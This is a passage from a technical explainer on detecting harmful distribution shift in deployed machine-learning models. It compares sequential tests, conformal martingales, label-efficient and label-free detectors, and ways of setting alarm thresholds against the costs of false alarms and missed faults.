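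With $\epsilon = -1$, a p-value of 0.2 multiplies the wealth by 1.3. If every p-value after a shift were 0.2, $1 would grow past $100 in 18 observations. Without a shift, the multiplier averages 1, but because gains and losses compound, a gambler who starts with $1 typically has about one cent left after 100 bets. A shift at that point would take about twice as long to detect as one at the start.

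Prinster and colleagues therefore spread the wealth over all three bets and keep moving some of it between them. They also use the *Shiryaev-Roberts procedure*, in which a new gambler with $1 in effect joins at every observation, and the alarm goes off when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches $c$ dollars. Without a shift, the average run length is then at least $c$ observations, but the procedure no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes nonconform, a software package that implements several conformal martingales.

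Podkopaev and Ramdas found that these martingales did not detect a harmful shift that was present from the first observation, because the shifted data were exchangeable with one another. When 100 normal observations came first, the martingales still missed a shift that cut accuracy by more than ten percentage points in most of the 50 runs. They also responded weakly to slow drift, and reacted to harmful and benign drift in much the same way.

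Shifted data also gradually come to look normal, because they join the data that new cases are compared with. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) expresses the p-value after a change as a mixture of comparisons with old and new data. If $T$ observations came before the change and $\ell$ have come since, the new data make up $\ell/(T+\ell)$ of the comparison group. After 100 normal and 100 shifted cases, the share is half, so another shifted case looks less unusual. Ranking new cases against a large, fixed set of reference data avoids both this problem and the missed shift at the start.

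### WATCH: adapting to mild shifts

A standard conformal martingale raises an alarm on any sufficiently clear departure from exchangeability, even a harmless one. Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to tolerate input shifts that a simple correction can handle. In their example, a hospital model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An influx of young adults, who are well represented in the training data, needs no alarm. An alarm might be needed for a much older population or a new microbe that is unusually severe in children.

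WATCH runs two martingales. One monitors only the inputs, and when it detects a change, WATCH begins to adapt by using a domain classifier to estimate how much more or less common each kind of input has become. If young adults rise from 20% to 40% of patients, each young adult in the reference data gets a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of 0.75. The main martingale then ranks new scores against the weighted reference data. If the model errs as often as before on each kind of patient, the p-values stay evenly spread and WATCH raises no alarm. An alarm means that the relation between inputs and labels has changed, or that the inputs have moved too far for the weights to correct.

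Prinster and colleagues tested this on data from a US survey of medical spending. They changed the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 cases and repeated the experiment 200 times. The model's 90% prediction intervals still contained at least 90% of the true values, so the shift was benign. On average, the standard martingale raised an alarm and WATCH did not.

They then brightened some CIFAR-10 photographs and averaged the results over five runs. With the mildest brightening and more than half the images untouched, only the standard martingale raised an alarm. WATCH reacted to medium brightening but did not reach its alarm threshold. It raised an alarm at the strongest level, when 30% of the images were untouched.

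WATCH's delay in detecting changes in the relation between inputs and labels was compared with that of Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk-tracking test. Each method had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

| Dataset | Average delay, WATCH | Average delay, risk-tracking test |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The advantage was much smaller when both methods were tuned for an average run length of 20,000. WATCH's delays were 102, 156 and 143 observations, compared with 111, 154 and 193 for the other method. Standard martingales were about as fast as WATCH throughout, so the weights reduce unnecessary alarms but do not speed up detection.

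Oda's reimplementation of WATCH gave less consistent results. It detected abrupt changes within 34 to 51 observations but missed three of five subtler ones. It also raised false alarms on two of five unchanged streams at every threshold tried, up to 10,000. Oda used few runs and was comparing WATCH with his own detector. Still, the false alarms are plausible, because WATCH's guarantee holds only if the weights are correct, and the system has to estimate them from data.

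### What breaks the guarantees

Consecutive observations are often correlated. If the correlation between each value and the next is 0.5 and halves with each further step, the variance of an average is about three times what the standard formula gives. A two-sided test at the 5% level then has a false-alarm rate of about 26%, even if the engineer runs it only once.

Sequential guarantees fail in the same way. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) attached a conformal martingale to models that forecast quantities such as electricity use, traffic and weather. If the data had been exchangeable, at most about 7 of the 135 runs should have raised any alarm at a level of 0.05. All 135 did, raising between 18 and 1,340 alarms each. On artificial exchangeable data, the same code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

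Not all of those alarms were false, since real weather and traffic do change. But Han and Qu also fed the system artificial data with no drift, and it raised alarms in all 60 runs. The system's scores were therefore not exchangeable even without drift, though the experiment did not show which part of the system was responsible. Replacing the martingale with CUSUM or Shiryaev-Roberts versions did not help, as both raised alarms in all 135 original runs at thresholds up to 100,000.

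Daily and seasonal cycles also cause false alarms. Suppose a CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$ uses the weekday mean as its baseline, and values are two standard deviations higher at weekends. Each weekend adds 3 to the sum and the next five weekdays remove only 2.5, so the alarm sounds on the fourth weekend even without random variation. *FLAME* reports that KSWIN, a detector that runs Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on a sliding window, returns many false positives on periodic data when the window is large.

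An engineer can remove a known cycle by subtracting the usual value for that hour or weekday, or by ranking Mondays only against other Mondays. Testing whole weeks at a time also works but delays detection. For a yearly cycle, the engineer needs reference data from the same season.

Slow drift is harder to detect, because a detector that updates its reference data can absorb the change before flagging it. CUSUM measures deviations from a fixed mean, so it accumulates evidence of slow drift, including benign drift. Some confidence sequences instead track the running average of a mean that can change over time. Podkopaev and Ramdas used one to detect a harmful change that arrived in steps of 200 observations. The betting-based sequences they used elsewhere assume a constant mean.

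| Method | Dependent neighbours | Cycles | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Not with standard thresholds | Only after removing the cycle | Detects drift from a fixed mean |
| ADWIN | No | Only after removing the cycle | Can detect it if the window can grow |
| Confidence sequence for a constant mean | No | Only after removing the cycle | Guarantee does not cover a moving mean |
| Confidence sequence for a moving mean | No | Yes, if the running average stays within bounds | Yes, but old data dilute the change |
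| Conformal martingale | No | Only after removing the cycle | Often misses it |
| WATCH | Not in general | Only if the weights can follow the cycle | Adapts to mild drift in the inputs |

For dependent data, the engineer can instead model the dependence. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes monitors that use a model of which distributions the next observation could have, given everything seen so far. The chance of ever giving a false alarm stays below $\alpha$ for any process that fits the model, including one with cycles or memory. The model is difficult to write because it must be broad enough to include normal behaviour but narrow enough to exclude harmful changes.

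Without such a model, the practical check is to run the complete monitor on a long stretch of past data from when the system worked well and count the alarms. Han and Qu recommend reporting this count alongside any theoretical guarantee.

### Resetting after an alarm

Once the evidence crosses the threshold, the team has to restart the test before the test can detect another change. If the alarm was false, or if engineers have repaired a broken data pipeline, the team can keep the old reference data. If the change is real and the team has accepted it or retrained the model, the test needs new reference data from after the change. After retraining, the team also has to rescore all the reference cases with the new model, because its errors differ from the old model's.

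Resetting automatically to the newest data is risky because it makes a harmful shift the new standard before anyone has looked at it. Automatic corrections can also make errors worse. Han and Qu's monitor restarted after every alarm and fired again every 5 to 10 steps during one difficult stretch of weather data. Each alarm triggered a correction to the forecasting system, and at the worst moment the squared error was about 12 times what it would have been without the monitor.

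Each restart also brings a new chance of a false alarm. Oda points out that a limit on the probability of ever giving a false alarm applies only until the next reset, and suggests making the level for the $r$-th run proportional to $1/r^2$. With a lifetime limit of 5%, the gambler's wealth would have to reach about \$33 to raise an alarm in the first run, \$132 in the second and \$296 in the third, so detection becomes slower after every reset. A team that expects frequent retraining may do better to choose an acceptable average run length and keep the same threshold each time.

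## Telling harmful shifts from benign ones

A two-sample test reacts to any change in the data, but a team usually wants to know whether the model has got worse. That requires evidence about the model's errors, ideally correct labels. A detector with fewer labels has to rely more on assumptions about how the data have changed, and its alarms are unreliable if those assumptions are wrong.

### Testing the risk itself

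Podkopaev and Ramdas test directly whether the deployment risk exceeds the reference risk by more than the tolerance. The test has to estimate both risks from samples, so it allows for error in both estimates.

1. The engineer chooses a loss, a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and a limit $\delta$ on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.
2. The engineer runs the model on labelled reference cases and computes an upper bound $U$ on the reference risk. The chance that $U$ is too low is at most $\delta/2$.
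3. As labels arrive in deployment, the monitor updates a lower bound $L_t$ on the average risk since monitoring began. The bound comes from a confidence sequence, so the chance that it is ever too high is also at most $\delta/2$.
4. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

If the shift is benign, an alarm can sound only if at least one of the bounds is wrong, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$.

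Suppose a model errs on 5% of 1,000 reference cases and $\delta$ is 5%, which leaves 2.5% for each bound. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1, gives

$$U = 0.05 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.025)}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.05 + 0.043 = 0.093$$

With a tolerance of five percentage points, the alarm threshold is about 14.3%. Using 10,000 reference cases shrinks the margin from 4.3 points to 1.4 and lowers the threshold to about 11.4%.

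The shift is harmful once the error rate exceeds 10%. But the test with 1,000 reference cases raises an alarm only when its lower bound on the error rate exceeds 14.3%. If the rate rises to 12% and stays there, a valid lower bound will almost certainly never get that high. Only a tighter bound on the reference risk can close this gap, no matter how many labels arrive in deployment.

A different method can give a tighter bound from the same data. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable losses possible, but the losses of a model that is right 95% of the time vary little. The exact binomial bound for 50 errors in 1,000 cases is about 6.5%, which sets the threshold at 11.5%. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, bounds that adapt to the observed variance detected harmful shifts more often and from fewer cases than Hoeffding's did.

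The number of deployment labels needed also depends on the threshold. Suppose the error rate jumps to 20% as soon as monitoring starts. Under Shekhar and Ramdas's formula for the width of a confidence sequence, which assumes normally distributed data, the alarm would come after roughly 800 labelled cases with a threshold of 14.3%, and roughly 350 with a threshold of 11.4%.

The test detects concept shift as readily as any other kind because it uses only the model's losses. With a confidence sequence for a moving mean, its guarantee holds however the distribution drifts, as long as the cases are independent. The test also works when labels arrive late, but the alarm is delayed too. If only some cases get labels, those cases have to be representative. A bank sees repayments only from the applicants it accepted, so it can't use them to measure how well the model now does on the applicants it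 rejected.

The loss must have a fixed maximum. An error rate has one, but a squared error in dollars may not. Without a maximum, a rare, enormous loss that has not appeared in any sample could dominate the risk.

A long period of good performance also makes a later change slower to detect. If the error rate is 5% for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 25%, the average since monitoring began takes about 8,700 more cases to reach 14.3%. A team can avoid this by starting a new test at every step and acting on the first alarm from any test. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a result by Lorden that the average time to a false alarm is then at least $1/\delta$ steps. For $\delta = 0.05$, that guarantees an average of only 20 steps, so the team has to use a much smaller $\delta$, which widens the bounds.

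Whether a change is harmful also depends on the choice of loss. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a network that outputs a set of possible labels, counting a loss whenever the set omitted the correct one. They tuned the sets on clean CIFAR-10 photographs to omit the correct label at most 10% of the time, then tested three strengths of artificial fog from CIFAR-10-C, which contains altered versions of the same photographs. With a tolerance of five percentage points, only the heaviest fog was consistently harmful. When they enlarged the sets to target a 5% miss rate, the fog did less damage, although the heaviest fog still consistently triggered an alarm. Using an ordinary error rate on the same photographs could lead to different conclusions.

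### Stretching a small number of labels

Teams often have labels for only a few cases, because an expert has to produce each one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, supplements the expert labels with *synthetic labels*, which another model produces for the unlabelled cases.

For example, suppose a stronger model labels thousands of new inputs, and the deployed model disagrees with it on 12% of them. The stronger model makes mistakes too, so an expert labels another 100 inputs. On those, the deployed model disagrees with the synthetic labels 10% of the time and with the expert 9% of the time. The synthetic labels therefore seem to overstate the error rate by one point, and the corrected estimate is 12% + (9% − 10%) = 11%. In general,

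$$\hat R = \eta\,\bar\ell_{\text{synthetic}}^{\text{ unlabelled}} + \left(\bar\ell_{\text{true}}^{\text{ labelled}} - \eta\,\bar\ell_{\text{synthetic}}^{\text{ labelled}}\right)$$

where $\bar\ell$ is an average loss and $\eta$, which is 1 in the example, sets how much weight the synthetic labels get. The two synthetic terms cancel on average, so the estimate is right on average even if the synthetic labels are bad. The monitor then compares bounds on the two risks in the same way as Podkopaev and Ramdas do. Its false-alarm guarantee needs no assumption about the quality of the synthetic labels.

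Good synthetic labels reduce the variance of the estimate. Suppose the true and synthetic error rates are both 10%, with 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one. If the true and synthetic errors correlate at 0.8, setting the weight $\eta$ to 1 more than halves the variance compared with using the true labels alone. If they correlate at only 0.4, a weight of 1 raises the variance by about 27%, while the best weight, about 0.38, lowers it by 15%. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep re-estimating the best weight from past data.

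In their image experiment, they monitored a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs while they gradually added noise. A much deeper network supplied the synthetic labels. Each step brought one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The true average risk crossed the harm threshold at step 600, and the new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760. The same test using only true labels raised one at about step 800, so the synthetic labels cut the delay by roughly a fifth. A label-free monitor by Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm. All these tests allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

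The deployed model can supply the synthetic labels itself if the loss is a squared error that depends on its confidence. An error rate would not work because it would always be zero when the labels are the model's own predictions. The squared error still carries information because it is larger when the model's confidence is lower. In that version of the experiment, the alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels only.

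The gain in speed is smaller than the reduction in variance might suggest. The corrected estimate can range from $-\eta$ to $1 + \eta$, while an ordinary loss stays between 0 and 1, and the confidence sequence has to allow for this wider range. Zhang and colleagues show that their monitor is faster only when the reduction in variance outweighs the effect of the wider range.

The method also needs labelled and unlabelled cases from the same period. Labels from last quarter can't correct synthetic labels for this quarter, because the stronger model may now make different mistakes. A lender that waits months for repayments would have to hold back the unlabelled cases as well, and would lose the early warning.

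### Labelling only the most unusual cases

Rabanser and colleagues propose a check that needs less labeling, for use after a two-sample test has detected a shift. They rank the new cases by how confidently a domain classifier assigns them to the new data, and an expert labels the cases at the top. If the deployed model's accuracy on those cases is well below its reference accuracy, they class the shift as harmful.

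They tried this on COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects taken through a full rotation, by comparing images from one half of the rotation with images from the other. Their tests clearly detected a shift between the two halves, and correctly found none when they mixed the angles across both sets. Accuracy did not drop on the new angles, so retraining in response to this shift would have been unnecessary. When they rotated, moved and enlarged MNIST digits by moderate amounts, accuracy on the most unusual images fell well below the reference level, and they classed that shift as harmful.

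Labelling the inputs ranked most unusual and measuring accuracy on them is a heuristic with no guaranteed false-alarm rate. It can overstate the harm because those inputs are not a random sample. If accuracy is 60% on unusual inputs and 95% on the rest, and unusual inputs make up 2% of the data, overall accuracy is only 0.7 points below 95%. The check can also miss harm after a pure concept shift, because the new inputs look like the old ones. The ranking is then arbitrary, and the two-sample test that should prompt the check may never detect the change. A random sample avoids both problems but needs more labels to find harm in a small part of the data.

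### Predicting the errors

A detector with no deployment labels has to estimate the model's errors. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues train a second model to predict the first model's error from the input. This can be easier than predicting the label. For example, if the first model does badly on one group of customers, the second only has to recognise that group.

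Even so, Amoukou and colleagues' error estimators were inaccurate. On tabular data on house prices, bike rentals, credit and health, the estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors. The researchers therefore use the estimates only to separate high errors from low ones, in three steps.

1. On labelled reference data, they choose one threshold for the true error, above which a case counts as high-error, and another for the estimated error, above which the detector flags the case. They consider only pairs of thresholds for which fewer than 20% of the flags are false, and pick the pair that catches the most high-error cases.
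2. In deployment, the detector tracks the share of cases it flags and subtracts the share of false flags in the reference data.
3. The detector raises an alarm when a lower bound on the result exceeds an upper bound on the corresponding reference share plus the tolerance.

Suppose the detector flags 12% of reference cases, with high-error cases accounting for 10 percentage points and false flags for the other 2. If it flags 20% of cases in deployment and false flags still make up no more than 2% of all cases, at least 18% are high-error. The false-alarm guarantee depends on false flags staying within that limit, and a shift would break this condition by bringing in more easy cases that resemble hard ones. In experiments by Amoukou and colleagues, the condition held about half the time, and when it failed, false flags often exceeded the limit by less than one percentage point.

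The final comparison has two versions. The cautious one raises an alarm only if the high-error cases flagged in deployment exceed all the high-error cases in the reference data, including those the estimator missed. It therefore has little statistical power, and it detected no shifts in the house-price data. The main version compares the flagged high-error cases in deployment with only the flagged ones in the reference data. It is much more powerful, but it can also raise an alarm when the model's errors have become easier to recognise rather than more common.

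Amoukou and colleagues tested the main version on more than 7,000 artificial shifts, which they made by leaving part of the data out of training and gradually bringing it back. They compared its results with those of the same test run on the true errors. The label-free version detected 83% of the shifts that the test on true errors classified as harmful, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method, which averages the estimated errors and applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

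Natural shifts were harder to detect. Using US census data, the researchers trained a model for each state in 2014 to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then ran each model on other states' data from 2014 to 2018. The detector found 48% of the harmful shifts, on average 427 cases after they began, and 2% of its alarms were false. The simpler method found 1% of the harmful shifts. The tolerance was zero, so any rise in error counted as harmful, and some of the missed shifts may have mattered little.

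### Disagreement between models

Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers fit the training data equally well but give opposite answers on half of the new inputs. On each of those inputs, one classifier is wrong, so at least one of the two has an error rate of 25% or more on the new data. The training data can't be used to determine which one.

Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced in 2022, trains new classifiers to perform like the deployed model on the training data while contradicting it on the new batch. If the classifiers can contradict the model much more often on the new batch than on unshifted data, Detectron raises an alarm.

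A classifier that disagrees with the deployed model may itself be wrong. Amoukou and colleagues give an example in which the model's boundary separates two classes perfectly, and the new data lie further to the right, where the model is still always correct. A differently shaped boundary can fit the old data just as well but misclassify many of the new points, so the disagreement is large even though the shift is harmless.

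They also compared Detectron with their own method on US health survey data in which the first 1,300 new cases had no shift. The table gives results for batches that extended beyond those cases.

| New cases | Harmful shifts detected, Detectron | False share of alarms, Detectron | Harmful shifts detected, error estimator | False share of alarms, error estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 96% | 61% | 40% | 2% |
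| 3,000 | 98% | 60% | 63% | 2% |
| 8,593 | 98% | 60% | 74% | 4% |

Detectron found nearly every harmful shift, but most of its alarms were false. It raised an alarm in 66% of runs with 100 unshifted cases and 88% of runs with 1,000, while the error estimator raised none. A calibrated test should rarely raise an alarm on unshifted data, so Detectron's settings or the way the researchers built the data probably contributed to these rates. The comparison also comes from the rival method's developers.

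Detectron also needs access to the training data during deployment, which privacy rules may forbid, and it has to train new classifiers for every batch. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search with random sampling in a method called D3M.

1. They train a network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over the scores for each class instead of fixed scores. The average over this distribution gives the model's answer.
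2. On a batch of held-out reference inputs, they draw many alternative sets of answers from the distribution and measure how often each set disagrees with the model's own answers. They record the highest disagreement rate, and repeat this for many batches.
3. In deployment, they compute the same number for each new batch. With a significance level of 10%, D3M raises an alarm if the number falls in the top tenth of the recorded values.

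The table shows how often three methods detected shifts known to reduce accuracy, at a significance level of 10%. The heart data and the tissue slides come from different hospitals, and CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10.

| Data | Inputs in the batch | Black-box shift detection | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 13% | 24% | 38% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 46% | 82% | 69% |
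| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 7% | 37% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 12% | 83% | 74% |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 16% | 97% | 89% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 87% | 96% | 99% |

Both disagreement methods did much better than black-box shift detection, which compares the distributions of the model's outputs. D3M was slightly weaker than Detectron on most of the larger batches, and its results varied far more. On batches of 50 heart patients, D3M's detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

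These shifts were all harmful, so the table can't show whether D3M ignores benign ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested that with hospital records and a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on admissions before 2018 and ran it on each later half-year. Its performance barely changed, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, doing so less often than the other methods they tested. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with a growing share of patients from other age groups. Performance fell clearly, and every method detected the larger shifts, so D3M's advantage in these records was that it raised fewer alarms when the drift was harmless.

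The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct label for a given input never changes. Under that assumption, Nguyen and colleagues tried to prove that a large rise in disagreement implies a rise in error. Their proof requires the disagreement rate to rise by more than twice the *total variation distance* between the old and new input distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to the same event. Disagreement between two models is such an event, so its rate can rise by at most that distance, and the condition can never hold. False alarms like the one in Amoukou and colleagues' example therefore remain possible.

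D3M can also miss a harmful shift however many inputs it receives. If the deployed model fits its training data poorly, many other classifiers fit equally well, and they may disagree with it as much on reference data as they would on new data. Nguyen and colleagues show that the detection rate is then about as low as the false-alarm rate, and recommend training a more accurate model. Even if the model is accurate on reference data, D3M can miss the shift when all the alternative classifiers make the same mistake as the model on new data, because there is no disagreement to detect.

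### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer they give, and the average of these probabilities is a simple estimate of accuracy. If the average falls from 95% to 88%, the estimated error rate rises from 5% to 12%. A variant is to set a confidence threshold so that the share of reference cases below it equals the error rate on those cases. The share of new cases below the same threshold then estimates the new error rate.

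A model's average confidence is a good estimate of its accuracy if the model is *calibrated*, meaning for example that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. But a model that is calibrated on the reference data can lose its calibration after a shift. Suppose half of the answers with 80% confidence concern younger patients and are right 95% of the time, while the other half concern older patients and are right 65% of the time, which averages to 80%. If only older patients arrive after the shift, the confidence of these answers stays at 80% but their accuracy falls to 65%.

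Amoukou and colleagues note that confidence methods may work well in practice but offer no guarantees, because the relation between confidence and error doesn't hold everywhere. They suggest that flagging a well-calibrated yes-or-no classifier's answers when their probability is near 0.5 could replace their error estimator. This would avoid training a second model, but the false-alarm guarantee would still depend on the share of false flags staying low.

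Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor, which raised no alarm in the noise experiment, also tracks a stand-in for the loss. Its assumption is somewhat weaker than Amoukou and colleagues', because it allows false flags to become more common if the detector also misses enough high-error cases to offset them. Zhang and colleagues object that such assumptions are hard to check. Checking them in deployment requires labels, and a team with labels could test the risk directly.

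### Why inputs alone cannot reveal the error

Some assumption about the labels is unavoidable. Suppose a lender's model approves every applicant in this month's batch, and consider two possibilities:

- All of the applicants repay, and the model's error rate is 0%.
- All of the same applicants default, and the model's error rate is 100%.

The applications, the model's scores, its confidence and its disagreement with other models are identical in both cases. Any detector that uses only these is equally likely to raise an alarm in either case. If its false-alarm rate is 5% when everyone repays, it has a 5% chance of detecting a model that is wrong about everyone. Rabanser and colleagues likewise observe that, without further assumptions, a shift can reduce a model's performance by any amount.

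The example relies on $P(Y \mid X)$ being free to change. Assuming it stays fixed helps only where the reference data cover the new inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulate points that either cluster around the centre of a circle (class 0) or lie near its edge (class 1). In the reference data, the edge points come only from the right-hand third, so a straight line separates the classes well. In deployment, points appear all around the edge, and the line misclassifies most of the new ones. By a rough calculation, the model is then wrong on about a third of all cases. With labels, their test detected the harm from a small number of cases.

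The same rule assigns the labels throughout, so this is pure covariate shift. But the reference data contain no points on the left, so they would look the same if the left side of the edge belonged to class 0, in which case the straight line would be right. A disagreement method could detect that the training data don't settle the labels on the left, but it couldn't determine whether the deployed model is wrong there.

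### Input drift as an early warning

Tests for input drift take little compute and need no labels, so a bank can run them months before it learns which loans have defaulted. They are also useful for detecting pipeline faults such as Uber's, which tend to show up in the inputs.

The objection is that drift correlates weakly with lost performance, as Leest and colleagues describe. The COIL-100 photographs and the hospital admissions after 2018 both drifted without harming performance.

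Suppose one shift in ten is harmful, and a detector has the alarm rates that *When to Trust a PFN* found for tests on output scores: 88% on harmful shifts and 53% on benign ones. An alarm raises the probability of harm from 10% to only 16%, and the absence of one lowers it to 3%. For maximum mean discrepancy, with rates of 94% and 83%, the probability is 11% after an alarm and 4% without one. The rates come from only 14 datasets, but they suggest that the absence of an alarm can be more informative than an alarm, though it offers no reassurance about concept shift.

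An alarm about input drift is therefore a good reason to collect labels but a weak reason to retrain a model. The team may not need many labels. A random sample of about 250 new cases is enough to distinguish an error rate of 15% from a tolerated 10%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, according to the sample-size formula for a reviewer's error counts. If an expert can label that many cases within a day or two, checking them is more reliable than using any of the label-free methods.

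When the only way to get labels is to wait, as with loans, a label-free harm detector is more useful. Amoukou and colleagues' detector has the best record on false alarms, but it misses about half of the harmful natural shifts. A bank should still run Podkopaev and Ramdas's test as repayments come in, because it is the only one of these methods that will eventually catch a change in who repays when the applications look the same.

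## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the detector

Every detector reduces the data to a number, and a team has to decide how large that number must get before someone investigates. Standard significance levels such as 0.05 are a poor guide because they don't account for how many monitors the team runs, how often real faults occur, or how serious each kind of mistake is.

### The threshold as a decision about costs

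Suppose a company runs 100,000 tests a day, perhaps one for each of 1,000 columns in each of 100 cities, and 10 of the monitored columns have a real fault. At a significance level of 0.01, with 80% power against these faults, the tests produce about 1,000 false alarms and 8 true ones a day. Less than 1% of the alarms correspond to a real fault.

A significance level of one in a million produces only one false alarm every ten days, but it misses most of the faults. In a one-sided test with a normally distributed statistic, 80% power at the 0.01 level means a fault moves the statistic by 2.33 + 0.84 = 3.17 standard deviations on average. The stricter threshold is at 4.75, so the statistic crosses it only when random variation adds at least another 1.58, which happens for about 6% of faults. The company now catches 0.6 faults a day instead of 8.

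More data would restore the power. Measured in standard deviations, the effect of a fault grows with the square root of the sample size, so getting back to 80% takes

$$\left(\frac{4.75 + 0.84}{2.33 + 0.84}\right)^2 \approx 3.1$$

times as much data per test. If data arrive at a constant rate, each test has to cover about three days instead of one.

To choose between these levels, the company needs to know what its mistakes cost. Let $c_F$ be the cost of investigating a false alarm and $c_D$ the cost of leaving a fault in place for another day. With 99,990 sound monitors, 10 faulty ones and a significance level of $\alpha$, the expected cost per day is

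$$99{,}990\,\alpha\,c_F + 10\,(1 - \text{power})\,c_D$$

The table assumes that a false alarm takes up \$50 of an engineer's time and that a day's delay costs \$5,000.

| Significance level | False alarms a day | Faults caught | Faults missed | Expected daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 8.0 | 2.0 | \$60,000 |
| 0.0012 | 120 | 5.5 | 4.5 | \$28,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 9.4 | \$47,000 |

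The middle level has close to the lowest possible cost. In general, an alarm is worth raising when the probability of a fault, given the data, exceeds $c_F/(c_F + c_D)$, which is about 1% here. The 0.01 level would be about right if a day's delay cost a thousand times as much as a false alarm. The one-in-a-million level would be right only if a false alarm cost more than twice as much as a day's delay.

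A daily test that misses a lasting fault can still detect it the next day. If the daily chances of detection are independent, the average wait for an alarm is 1.25 days at 80% power and about 18 days at 6%. The test may never detect a fault that ends on its own.

The cost of delay, $c_D$, also differs between monitors, so they shouldn't all have the same threshold. A fault in a column the model barely uses does little damage, so its monitor should raise an alarm only on strong evidence. One way to estimate $c_D$ is to feed corrupted data to a model and measure the loss, as Uber's simulations do.

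### Getting more from the same monitors

A team can limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of fixing the significance level in advance. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. For a chosen limit $q$, it sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, and raises an alarm for the monitors with the $k$ smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, the false discovery rate is at most $q$.

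The threshold adapts to the number of faults. With $q$ = 10% and no faults, the chance of any alarm that day is at most 10%. If an outage breaks 1,000 of the 100,000 monitors at once, the threshold loosens to about 0.0005, and the procedure catches about 450 of the faults with about 50 false alarms. But on an ordinary day with 10 faults, it catches only about 7% of them, hardly more than the fixed threshold of one in a million catches, because faults this faint and rare are hard to distinguish among 100,000 p-values.

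A *persistence rule* raises an alarm only if a monitor crosses its threshold several days in a row. If there is no fault and the days are independent, the chance of crossing the 0.01 threshold three days in a row is one in a million. A three-day fault with an 80% chance of crossing each day has a 51% chance of crossing on all three. A one-day test with a one-in-a-million false alarm rate would catch the same fault only 6% of the time, but a test at that rate on the three days' pooled data would catch it 77% of the time. The persistence rule is less sensitive than pooling because it treats large and marginal deviations alike. It is simple to add to an existing monitor and filters out one-day anomalies such as public holidays, but it also misses real faults that last only a day.

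Grouping related monitors can reduce the number of notifications or tests. Suppose the 100,000 monitors form 2,000 groups of 50. If the columns in a group always fluctuate together, the 1,000 daily false alarms at the 0.01 level come from only about 20 groups, and an engineer can dismiss each group quickly. If the columns are independent, about 790 groups contain at least one false alarm, so grouping the notifications hardly helps. Running one test per group allows a looser level of 0.00005 for the same 0.1 false alarms, which raises the power to 23% against faults that move the whole group. But averaging 50 independent columns when only one is faulty shrinks the effect of the fault from 3.2 standard deviations to 0.45.

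| Rule | Days of data | False alarms per round of tests | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 | 80% |
| Level of one in a million | 1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 1 | 0.2 | 7% |
| One test per group of 50 | 1 | 0.1 | 23% (whole group affected) |
| Level of 0.01, two days in a row | 2 | 10 | 64% |
| Level of 0.01, three days in a row | 3 | 0.1 | 51% |
| Level of one in a million, pooled data | 3 | 0.1 | 77% |
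| False discovery rate of 10%, pooled data | 3 | 1 | 89% |

False-discovery control becomes worthwhile once faults stand out clearly in the data. With three days of pooled data, it raises the share of faults caught from 77% to 89% and adds about one false alarm per round.

These figures assume that the data in healthy columns doesn't change, but real columns also drift harmlessly. *Lightweight Automated Feature Monitoring for Data Streams* (Conde, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) describes a system from the fraud-detection company Feedzai that sets thresholds from each column's normal variation. The system measures how far short stretches of the reference period, such as single weeks, differ from the whole period. The p-value of a new week is the share of those differences that are larger than the new week's difference. A column that has always varied from week to week therefore has to move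 further than a stable one to cause an alarm.

The system then applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction, a slightly more powerful form of the Bonferroni correction. The correction requires a good estimate of the most extreme differences. Conde and colleagues calculate that testing 100 columns at an overall level of 0.01 requires about 92,000 sampled points in time, and the same formula gives 160 million for 100,000 columns. The formula assumes that the samples are independent, but six months of history contain only 26 separate weeks. Thousands of overlapping samples from those weeks cannot be used to estimate how unusual a once-a-decade week would look.

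### Alert fatigue

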